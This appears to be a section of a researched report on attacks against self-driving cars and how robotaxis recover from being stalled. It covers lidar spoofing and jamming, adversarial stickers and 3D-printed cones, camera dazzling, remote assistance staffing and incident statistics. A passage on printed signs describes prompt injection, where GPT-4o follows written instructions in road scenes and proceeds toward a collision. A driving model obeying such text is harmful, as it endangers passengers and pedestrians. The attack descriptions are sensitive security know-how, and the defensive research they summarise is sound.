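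Early attempts to create false objects were crude. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying spoofed signals to the perception software in Baidu's Apollo produced no false obstacles. The spoofing equipment could imitate far fewer reflected pulses than a real car returns, and only across a much narrower angle. Until recently, researchers also tested spoofing almost entirely on lidars that stood still or moved at walking pace, no more than 15 meters away.

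Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on faster vehicles and presented the results in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Aiming is the main difficulty, because an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 meters at a distance of 100 meters. At that range a lidar is too small for an ordinary camera to find, but it constantly emits infrared light. The researchers' device follows this light with an infrared camera, and a motor keeps the lasers pointed at the source. Its parts cost about $2,300. The team also used laboratory instruments and a laptop worth about $11,400, though they say cheaper electronics could replace the most expensive instrument.

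In the main test, a car with a lidar on its roof approached a person standing two meters to the side of its lane on a private road. The attack began when the car was about 110 meters from the device. With the car traveling at 60 km/h (37 mph), the attack hid the person from the detection software at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 meters away. Braking from that speed takes about 20 meters, and half a second of reaction time would add another 8. A car that depended on this lidar would detect the person too late to stop. A human was driving the test car, so the failed detections had no effect on it.

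The researchers also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, one of the open-source projects in the PlanFuzz study. Without interference, it stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, at no more than 5 km/h, it drove into it. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in its lidar data and stayed there until the attack ended. These tests show that false data can change what a self-driving vehicle does, but they were done only at low speeds and with an older model of lidar.

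### How well the defenses work

To place a false wall, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. Newer lidars vary the timing at random, a feature their makers added to keep lidars from interfering with one another. If the timing shifts by up to 200 nanoseconds (an illustrative figure), the false points scatter over 30 meters of depth and no longer form a wall. Researchers proposed random pulses as a defense years ago, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020).

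Several members of the same team had already compared nine lidars from both generations in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New Gen*, presented at NDSS in 2024. Most earlier work had used a single older model, and the assumptions drawn from it failed for the other eight. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reported that the newer lidars were good at preventing false objects, but that the researchers could still hide real objects from both generations. Hiding an object with a flood of pulses doesn't require matching the lidar's timing.

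Some newer lidars have a further safeguard called pulse fingerprinting. They seem to send pulses in pairs with a random gap and accept a return only if its gap matches. A flood of pulses can still match by chance if the pulses are close enough together, but firing that fast overheats the attacker's laser and weakens it. In the 2025 study, the ordinary flood removed at most about 20 percent of the points from two lidars with fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues then fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so the laser could cool between scans. From two meters away, this removed 96 percent of the points from one lidar and all of them from the other.

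On the road, the evidence against fingerprinting is weaker than it first appears:

| Distance from the person, at 60 km/h | Attack success | Person detected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50 meters | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 meters | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 meters | 50% | 49% |

With no attack, the software missed the person about half the time at 20 to 30 meters. If every miss counts as a successful attack, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance. The headline result doesn't have this problem because it came from a lidar without fingerprinting. With that lidar and no attack, the software found the person every time between 10 and 40 meters.

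Checking sensors against each other should make a crash less likely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how sensor attacks affect driving, links hidden objects to a collision only if the software trusts the lidar over the other sensors and the attack continues without a break as the car gets close. Sato and colleagues agree that cameras and radar could help, but consider today's sensor fusion far from sufficient. Their device tracks only one lidar, which they suggest may be enough because lidars on the same car tend to scan different areas. Waymo says its sensors' views overlap, but nobody has published a test of this attack on its cars.

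The car can also watch for signs of the attack. The random scatter looks nothing like a street, so Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognize it and slow the car down. Several of them continued this work in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), which covers both carrying out and detecting the attacks. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* proposes recovering the scene from the full light signal that reaches the lidar, before the sensor reduces it to a set of points.

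Spoofing can also affect a car's estimate of its own position. Many driverless vehicles locate themselves by matching new lidar data to earlier scans, so false points that move in a coordinated way can shift the estimate. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made this work in cities and indoor spaces, where buildings and other distinctive shapes usually make simpler attacks fail. Their defense compares the lidar's estimate with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A laser can't mislead these sensors because they receive no light, so a growing disagreement between the two estimates reveals the attack.

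### Printed instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and responds in text. Developers hope that such a model will handle unusual scenes better because it can reason about what the cameras show. But it may also treat words that appear in the street as instructions.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a way to design signs whose words make a driving model do what an attacker wants. Their software starts with a list of possible phrases and tries them in different colors on images of a scene. It keeps the versions that most often produce the intended action, then searches for better ones. It scores each sign on several images because an attacker can't know exactly what the car's camera will record. In one example, pedestrians were crossing and the model ignored a sign telling it to proceed, but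 it obeyed the same word in different colors.

The researchers tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model questions about images from six cameras. When signs were digitally added to images that the design software had not used, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's intended action in 82 percent of attempts, compared with 2 percent without a sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose it in 51 percent of attempts with a sign and 33 percent without one, so the sign had much less influence on it.

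In a physical test, the team placed printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another one. GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed 88 percent of the time when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5 percent when it was nearby, compared with 4 percent without a sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as evidence that it was safe. The researchers scored GPT-4o's answers to photographs taken in different lighting and from different positions, so the results don't show what would happen at a particular driving speed.

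A conventional planner that receives only a list of objects cannot follow a written sentence, so this attack works only where a language model helps choose the car's actions. Burbano and colleagues proposed defenses, such as filtering text out of the images, but did not test them. They also pointed out that a car that ignored all text would miss instructions it needs to follow, because road workers sometimes give them on signs.

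*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports that a model told to drive ahead turned right because a roadside advertisement read "TURN RIGHT". The same model drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. The proposed defense checks whether an instruction makes sense given the rest of the scene, and in these examples it distinguished the misleading advertisement from the useful warning. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how often the check would work on real streets.

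### Altered road signs

Other attacks use patterns that mean nothing to people. Software learns to recognize a stop sign from many features of its image, and a carefully designed sticker can disturb enough of them to stop the software from detecting the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system.

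In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked how well such results hold up. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and tried them on four recent consumer car models from popular brands, which have driver assistance but are not robotaxis. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon sun, starting each one about 50 meters from the sign and driving at 5 mph.

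The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, three times each. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, which both involved hiding a stop sign from the same model of car. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks designed on one system and tried on another.

The way cars store detected signs may explain part of the difference. The researchers held up a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this design keeps a detected sign in memory until it passes the sign's location, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to keep the car from detecting it even once.

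Suppose a car has 10 independent chances to detect a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign 90 percent of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.) The chance of hiding it throughout is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A false sign only has to succeed once. Even if it fools the software on just 10 percent of occasions, the chance that the car will detect it at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 percent succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time. But memory also makes a car more vulnerable to signs that don't belong there, because if it detects one by mistake, even briefly, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. Deciding how long a car should remember a sign therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as deciding how long it should remember an officer's hand signal.

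### A cone that the software misses

A car that combines cameras with lidar, which measures shape, should be able to detect an attack that affects only one of them. For example, a sticker on a sign changes the camera image but hardly affects lidar, while a laser aimed at the lidar may leave the camera image intact. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented objects, including a traffic cone, whose shape misleads both sensors.

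Their software began with a digital model of an ordinary cone and simulated how it would appear in a camera image and in lidar data. It then calculated which small changes to the surface would lower the detection software's confidence that anything was there, adjusted the shape and repeated the process. The result looked like a slightly worn or broken cone. The method requires full knowledge of the car's perception software, which the researchers had because they attacked Apollo and Autoware, which are both open source.

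The altered objects escaped detection more than 91 percent of the time when the researchers added them to recorded street scenes. The team then 3D-printed an object, and a real lidar mounted on a vehicle missed it in 107 of 108 frames. The researchers needed a miniature setup to test the camera and lidar together, and the object escaped both in 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

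Unlike an ordinary cone, which a robotaxi detects and stops for, this cone causes a collision because the car's perception software doesn't detect it. A light plastic cone would do little damage to the car, so the attack is most dangerous with a heavy object. The attack also has to work on software that the attacker can't inspect. Objects designed for one of the tested systems fooled another about 75 percent of the time, but those were research and open-source systems from 2021 or earlier. The rate may not be the same for a commercial robotaxi, given Wang and colleagues' later results with road signs.

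The study attacked cameras and lidar but not radar. Radar might help detect a large metal object, though a small plastic cone reflects little of its signal. Tracking over time could also help, because a car that detects the object once from farther away could keep it in memory. However, Cao and colleagues tested their objects from many positions and angles, and the attack's average success rates were still above 95 percent. Tracking would be of little use against an object that the software never detects.

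### Dazzling a camera

A camera is easier to disturb than a lidar because it accepts ordinary light from any source. Each pixel can collect only a limited amount of light during a short exposure, and once it reaches that limit it records plain white. A bright beam also scatters inside the lens, so the glare covers more of the image than the lamp itself.

The camera can shorten its exposure to compensate for a bright lamp, but then it loses the dark parts of the scene. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark street normally produces a signal of 500 units, and random noise produces 10. If the lamp makes the camera cut its exposure to a hundredth, the pedestrian's signal falls to 5 and disappears in the noise. Cameras that combine long and short exposures lose less, and cameras facing other directions may not be affected. Lidar and radar can still locate the pedestrian.

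Dazzling a camera takes little skill when the car is stationary, but a moving car quickly takes the lens out of a narrow beam. The attack is also hard to hide because the image suddenly goes white. Sato and colleagues mention that Tesla's cars display an alert when none of the three front cameras is working properly. That check is useful, but in a car with no driver the software has to handle the failure.

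Light can add false details to a camera's image as well as erase real ones. Researchers have used a projector to make a car's camera pick up false traffic signs, according to *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes a less noticeable method, in which ultraviolet light makes ink on a real sign glow. The researchers drove a Tesla Model Y on a closed road but fed dashcam video to research models on a computer, so they didn't test Tesla's own software.

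Brighter light greatly weakened the effect. The ink hid the sign from one detection model 92 percent of the time in dim light of 200 lux, but 31 percent of the time at 3,000 lux, the brightest condition tested. Wang and colleagues ran their sign tests at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, roughly ten times brighter. An attack that depends on added light may therefore work at dusk but fail on a sunny afternoon.

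### Why people on the street use cones

The laboratory attacks mostly aim for a missed stop, while people on the street usually want the car to stop:

| Method | What the test used | Intended effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser that hides a person | Human-driven car on a private road | Missed stop | Other sensors; pulse fingerprinting, in part |
| Laser that creates a wall | Small vehicle running Autoware | Unneeded stop | Random pulse timing |
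| Printed instruction | GPT-4o and a small robot car | Wrong action, such as a missed stop | The car must use a model that follows written text |
| Sticker that hides a sign | Four consumer car models | Missed stop | Memory of signs already detected |
| Reshaped cone | Apollo, in simulation | Missed stop | Knowledge of the perception software |
| Ordinary cone on the hood | Waymo and Cruise cars on city streets in 2023 | Unneeded stop | The car must be stationary |

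The simplest reason to choose a cone over a laser is cost. Cones are easy to find, while the equipment for the 2025 laser study cost nearly $14,000. Skill probably matters more. The study involved nine researchers from two universities, who had to combine optics, electronics and trained tracking software. Anyone can learn to place a cone from a two- or three-second video.

Someone who puts a cone on a car can also see at once whether it has worked. An infrared laser is invisible, so an attacker who fails might not know whether the cause was bad aim, a newer lidar or a camera that detected the object anyway. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that spoofing is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because it requires precise aim, exact timing and constant contact with the sensor. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that stickers are similarly uncertain, since they worked perfectly on one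 car's stop-sign detection and not at all on the others.

Stopping a car is also much easier than making it crash. A single believable obstacle may be enough to stop it, because the software is designed to give way when in doubt. To cause a crash, an attacker has to keep every useful sensor from revealing the danger until it is too late to brake. Defenses that make spoofing harder, such as checking one sensor against another, do nothing against a semantic denial of service that uses a cone, because the cone is a real obstacle and the check only confirms that it is there.

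The aims partly overlap, since the false wall also made a vehicle stop. It would have one advantage over a cone, which is that the attacker could stay at the roadside instead of approaching a car covered in cameras. Sato and colleagues see no major technical barrier to using their system on public roads and suggest that someone might do so to damage a company's reputation. But random pulse timing blocks the false wall, the attack that would best replace a cone. The flood of pulses that still works against newer lidars hides real objects, which endangers pedestrians and passengers. It would not have suited Safe Street Rebel, whose members tried to avoid cars with people inside.

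Printed signs could change this comparison. Designing one takes skill, but anyone with a printer can copy it, and Burbano and colleagues' signs worked on images they weren't designed for. If robotaxis come to rely on vision-language models that follow instructions on signs, a sign could become as cheap and easy to use as a cone. It could also make the car move when it should wait, which a cone on the hood can't do.

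None of the known attacks in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Denver required a false signal. A short laser attack would leave no mark on the car and could look like an ordinary sensor fault, so outsiders would have trouble recognizing one. The operator would have the best chance of identifying it from the recorded sensor data.

Sato and colleagues recommend that a car slow down or enter some other safe state when it detects jamming, which is sensible if it would otherwise drive without reliable data. But if the safe state is a stop, an attack meant to cause a crash may still leave the car stuck in the road, as a cone on the hood does, until the interference ends or someone helps it.

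## Getting a stopped car moving again

Most stops end without anyone's help. When a Waymo can't immediately resolve a situation, it can ask remote assistance, staff elsewhere who advise the software but don't steer the car. The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime and, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), resolves the vast majority of these situations itself. Otherwise the car may wait until a remote worker replies or, if advice isn't enough, until somebody reaches it. The stop can last from a few seconds to most of an hour.

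### What a remote worker can do

The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. They can rewind the video, which helps if someone has just put down a cone and walked off. Many requests need only a short answer, such as which lane an odd row of cones is meant to close. In harder cases, the worker can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.

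The software checks each suggestion against the latest sensor data and can reject or delay it. In February 2026, Waymo gave an example in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff. A car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the worker proposed that it merge again.

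This check doesn't catch every mistake. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The software can reject a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it is less able to correct a wrong answer about what a scene means, since it may have sent the question because it couldn't interpret the scene.

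Waymo's staff can't drive a car remotely in the ordinary sense. If a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specialist can make it move forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle, but as of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Markey's office reported that Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph.

### When somebody has to go to the car

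Nobody can lift a cone off a hood from a remote desk. Unless a passerby removes it, Waymo has to send a roadside crew, which is much slower. Suppose a remote worker spends 30 seconds on each request, while a crew needs 20 minutes to reach a car, clear it and move on. In an hour the worker can help 120 cars and the crew only three. (These times are illustrative.)

| What is holding the car | Can remote advice free it? | What else may be needed |
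|---|---|---|
| Confusing lane markings or cones in the road | Usually, if there is a clear path | A crew, if the car rejects every path |
| A dark traffic signal | Yes, once a worker replies | A driver, if nobody replies |
| A cone on the hood | No | Someone to remove it |
| A person at the bumper | Not while they stay there | Police, if the person won't leave |
| Slashed tires or an empty battery | No | A tow truck |

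Firefighters can't always wait for a crew. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the city's emergency services, describes San Francisco's procedure. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

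Moving a stopped car can be quick when someone at the company answers. At the scene of a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer got into a Waymo after about 30 seconds. While talking to the company, he took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), but it took an officer away from the shooting.

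### Seventy people for the whole fleet

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time for its roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter. A more experienced Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with crashes, police and towing.

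The workers wait in a shared pool rather than each watching a set of cars, and the system assigns each request to an available person with the right certification. This is efficient on an ordinary day, because 43 cars rarely need help at once. But a local emergency can use up staff time that cars in other cities need.

Waymo says an average request gets a response in "a matter of seconds", including the time a worker takes to review it. Let n be the number of workers and t the minutes each spends on a request. Together they clear n / t requests a minute. With 70 workers and an illustrative 30 seconds per request, that is

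70 / 0.5 = 140 requests a minute,

so 300 simultaneous requests would take a little over two minutes to clear. If each request took five minutes, because workers had to study a chaotic street or a car kept rejecting their suggestions, the same staff would clear only 14 a minute. The last of the 300 cars would then wait about 21 minutes.

It is unknown how close Waymo normally comes to its limit. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called its figures confidential but said its cars now send fewer requests per mile than they used to. Its fleet later grew to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road*. At that size, 70 workers would have about 57 cars each.

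A company can also limit the number of requests by taking cars off the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The power cut of December 2025

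On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

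According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 and tried to park its cars or return them to depots.

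At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says the count also includes cars that were only stuck in traffic. The cars averaged about two stops each, though some news reports treated the figure as a count of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times.

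Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to explain why the remote staff fell so far behind. If 2,000 of the 7,000 crossings happened in the worst hour and every one needed a confirmation, there would have been about 33 requests a minute. At 30 seconds each, those would occupy only 17 workers. So either each request took much longer than usual, or cars sent repeated requests, or far fewer than 70 people were available and certified to answer them.

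Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested some possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he first wrote before Waymo published its explanation. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or the cars might have rejected everything the staff proposed. Or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can make delays grow faster than a shortage of staff would. This last possibility fits best with the backlog Waymo described. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff have to free the cars in the right order, which is hard if the system handles each request separately.

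Smith raises a more basic objection to a car that waits in a traffic lane. A car at level 4 of driving automation must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, or a stable stop, without human help, whereas a level 3 car relies on a person to take over when needed. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't and waits there until someone helps. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote worker responds. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but in December the connection was apparently working and the answers were late.

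### Blocked ambulances and buses

The fire department identified three cases that day in which Waymos hindered its work. One car blocked traffic at the burning substation, so firefighters had to move it before more units could arrive. Another blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

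The third car blocked Grant Avenue while a fire unit was on its way to a building fire. The city had messaged the company at 5:32 to keep its cars out of the area, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. That day, 911 calls were about 40 percent above average. The hotline had failed before, on June 8, 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

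SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, once for 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Cars returning to a depot may still have had to cross dark intersections.

The true number is probably higher. San Francisco compiles these incidents from calls to 911 and 311 (its non-emergency line), and from reports by fire officials and transit operators, who have more urgent work than reporting during an emergency. The city found at least four cases in which emergency crews moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. Waymo's own records would be more complete, but the company treats the detailed data as confidential, so the city can't see where each car stopped or for how long.

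This problem predates Waymo's large fleet. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with San Francisco's emergency crews, a number that later rose to 74. It also mentions a group of robotaxis that became stranded when a concert elsewhere overloaded the cellular network. City records showed stops lasting from minutes to hours (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023).

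After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now mark a whole area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could close roads and disrupt phone networks as well. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Koopman thinks regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

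### The Fourth of July

San Francisco's next large stall, on July 4, 2026, happened without a power cut. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for a fireworks show, according to Entrepreneur, and dozens of Waymos stalled in the traffic afterward. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow. KQED found that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and some people spent over three hours behind robotaxis. Lines of Waymos also held up shuttles and city buses, according to The Frisc.

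Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians until they became immobilized in travel lanes. This resembles the freezing robot problem, since a crowd leaving a show may not open a clear path for hours, and remote staff can't create one. An electric car also uses power for its computers and air conditioning while it stands still. A long wait can drain the battery of a car that at first needed only remote advice, and the tow truck it now needs has to get through the same traffic.

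In the statement Barmann quotes, Waymo pointed to other large events it had served, including World Cup games, and promised to work with the city on what it had learned, but it didn't explain the stalls. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove, before deploying their cars, that the cars can keep traffic moving in such conditions. KQED later reported on a bill to improve coordination between driverless-car companies and emergency crews.

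### Fifty cars to a dead end

Customers can also deliberately cause a jam without touching a car. In October 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for online pranks, announced that 50 people had ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. He compared it to flooding a website with requests until it stops working. He said nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo stopped pickups in the surrounding blocks until morning.

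Fifty cars the length of a Waymo Jaguar, with 2 meters between them, form a line about 335 meters long. On a dead-end street too narrow for them to pass one another, the last car in has to be the first out. A car could be stuck there even if its software were working perfectly. The company can prevent such a jam more easily than a coning, because it receives every order before it sends a car and could limit how many go to one block. Halting pickups, as Walz says Waymo did, keeps more cars from joining the line but doesn't free those already in it.

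### California's new deadlines

A California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, imposed stricter requirements starting July 1, 2026, three days before the fireworks. Companies must staff a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. In December a dispatcher had spent most of 53 minutes on hold. Emergency officials can also mark off an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

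Since the same date, police have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, an officer could pull the car over but had no driver to ticket. Blocking an intersection can be a traffic violation, so officers could presumably use the notices for some stalled cars as well as for illegal turns.

The deadlines cover how fast a company answers and directs its cars, but not how fast a stuck car moves. An order to leave the area won't free a car with a cone on its hood or a crowd around it. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a car even after firefighters reach them. The firefighters then have to move it themselves.

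## How often it happens

The count of attacks on robotaxis in Denver that autumn depends on the source. Waymo's investigator told the police about roughly 30 incidents involving the man with the cones and eggs, but the company sought criminal charges over only seven. Federal crash data probably include none of them, because throwing an egg isn't a crash.

No agency or company seems to publish a full count of attacks for any American city. The available figures come from records kept for other reasons, and each kind of record leaves out a different part of the problem.

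| Source | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes with an injury or enough damage, including rammings | Conings, blocked cars, threats |
| California collision reports | Collisions during testing, however slight | Some serious crashes; anything without a collision |
| Police records | Incidents that somebody reported | Incidents that the company or rider kept to themselves |
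| City logs | Blocked roads, near misses and other complaints about the cars | Most attacks on the cars |
| Company records | Probably most attacks, since the cars film their surroundings | Nothing obvious, but outsiders see only what the company releases |
| News and social media | Fires, frightened passengers, anything with a good video | Minor incidents that nobody filmed |

### Federal crash reports

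The largest public collection of crash reports comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It requires companies to report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had certain consequences, such as a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow or a certain amount of property damage. A cone on the hood normally causes none of these. Slashed tires cost enough to meet the property damage criterion, but it's doubtful that slashing a tire counts as a crash. The parked Waymos that burned in Los Angeles may not qualify either, if their driving systems were off.

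The reporting rules also changed on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had to report crashes with any amount of damage, as Waymo (2025) explains in the notes to its safety data. Now a company can generally leave out a crash without injuries if another vehicle hit its car and did no more than $1,000 of damage. A light, deliberate bump from another driver could therefore appear in the 2024 data but not in the 2026 data.

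Each federal report includes a short description of the crash, and a researcher could search these for words such as "vandalized", "punched" or "intentionally". Nobody seems to have published a full count of this kind, and it would probably be too low, because the companies write the descriptions and often omit facts that they enter elsewhere on the same form. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to classify the descriptions of 2,450 incidents from 2021 to August 2026. In 512 crashes the company named a police agency on the form, but at least 237 of those descriptions didn't mention the police. A company that leaves out the police may also leave out that the other driver seemed to be acting on purpose. It can also ask NHTSA to keep the whole description confidential.

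Reading every report by hand would work better, but it's slow. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did this in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents, since companies often report the same crash more than once, then coded each incident for the type of crash, the vehicle mainly responsible and whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They didn't code whether anyone had acted on purpose, so their work gives no count of attacks. They concluded that reading reports by hand can't continue as the number of incidents grows.

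Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) comes closest to a count of attacks. It reviews Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Only one looked deliberate. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo and, after the Waymo stopped, backed into it twice.

Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, so the rate is about one apparent ramming per 100 million miles. A single case is a weak basis for a rate. If the true average were four over that distance, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of seeing one or none. The figure also leaves out rammings that hurt nobody and set off no airbag, which may well be more common.

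### State and city records

Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report every collision, however minor the damage, so its records should in principle include minor attacks that the federal rules now miss. But The Frisc found that even some serious Waymo crashes were missing from the state's files, including a six-car pileup in January 2025 that killed a man. Teoh and colleagues describe the reports as a requirement for companies that are testing cars, which suggests that crashes in Waymo's commercial service may not have to be reported.

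City logs mostly cover harm that robotaxis do to other people. Austin had recorded 230 issues since 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), with examples including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. During the Week of Cone, Fortune (2023) reported that San Francisco's fire department had logged 66 incidents in a little over a year, but these were the fire chief's complaints about the cars, not a tally of conings. CNN later reviewed public records and videos and found hundreds of incidents, which were again mistakes by Waymo's cars, according to SFist (2026). Including these totals in a count of attacks would inflate it.

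City logs can also miss most of the incidents they are meant to record. Austin recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car in 2024, while The Texas Tribune counted just under two dozen federal reports for the city that year. San Francisco has a public online form, *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, but the city promises only that staff will review the reports for data analysis, so a passerby who sees someone kick a robotaxi has little reason to fill it in.

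### Twenty-one attacks in Chandler

The oldest series of counts comes from police records. People in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, attacked Waymo's test minivans at least 21 times between 2017 and the end of 2018, according to 9to5Google's *Arizona residents unhappy with Waymo slashing tires and derailing self-driving cars* (2018), which drew on The New York Times. The vans in these accounts had safety drivers on board, so they weren't yet robotaxis.

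Attackers threw rocks, and one slashed the tires of a van waiting at an intersection. In August 2018, a man with a handgun tried to frighten a safety driver and later faced charges of aggravated assault and disorderly conduct. One Jeep driver allegedly tried to run vans off the road six times.

Twenty-one attacks in two years is about one every five weeks. Jalopnik's headline, *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*, puts them all in one year, which would double the rate. The number of attacks per mile can't be calculated because the count doesn't come with mileage for Chandler.

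The true number was probably higher, and The Independent noted that many other incidents may have gone unreported. Waymo told its safety drivers to call its own dispatchers first, and one incident reached the police four days late. Some drivers asked the police not to seek a prosecution. In one case a manager showed an officer video of a car swerving at a van but wouldn't let him keep the video. Waymo denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity and said it reported incidents it considered dangerous.

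The count also excludes incidents outside the city. In neighboring Tempe, a Waymo driver told police that the driver of a Toyota Camry had tried to force him off the road on March 20, 2018, according to Phoenix New Times. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe two days earlier.

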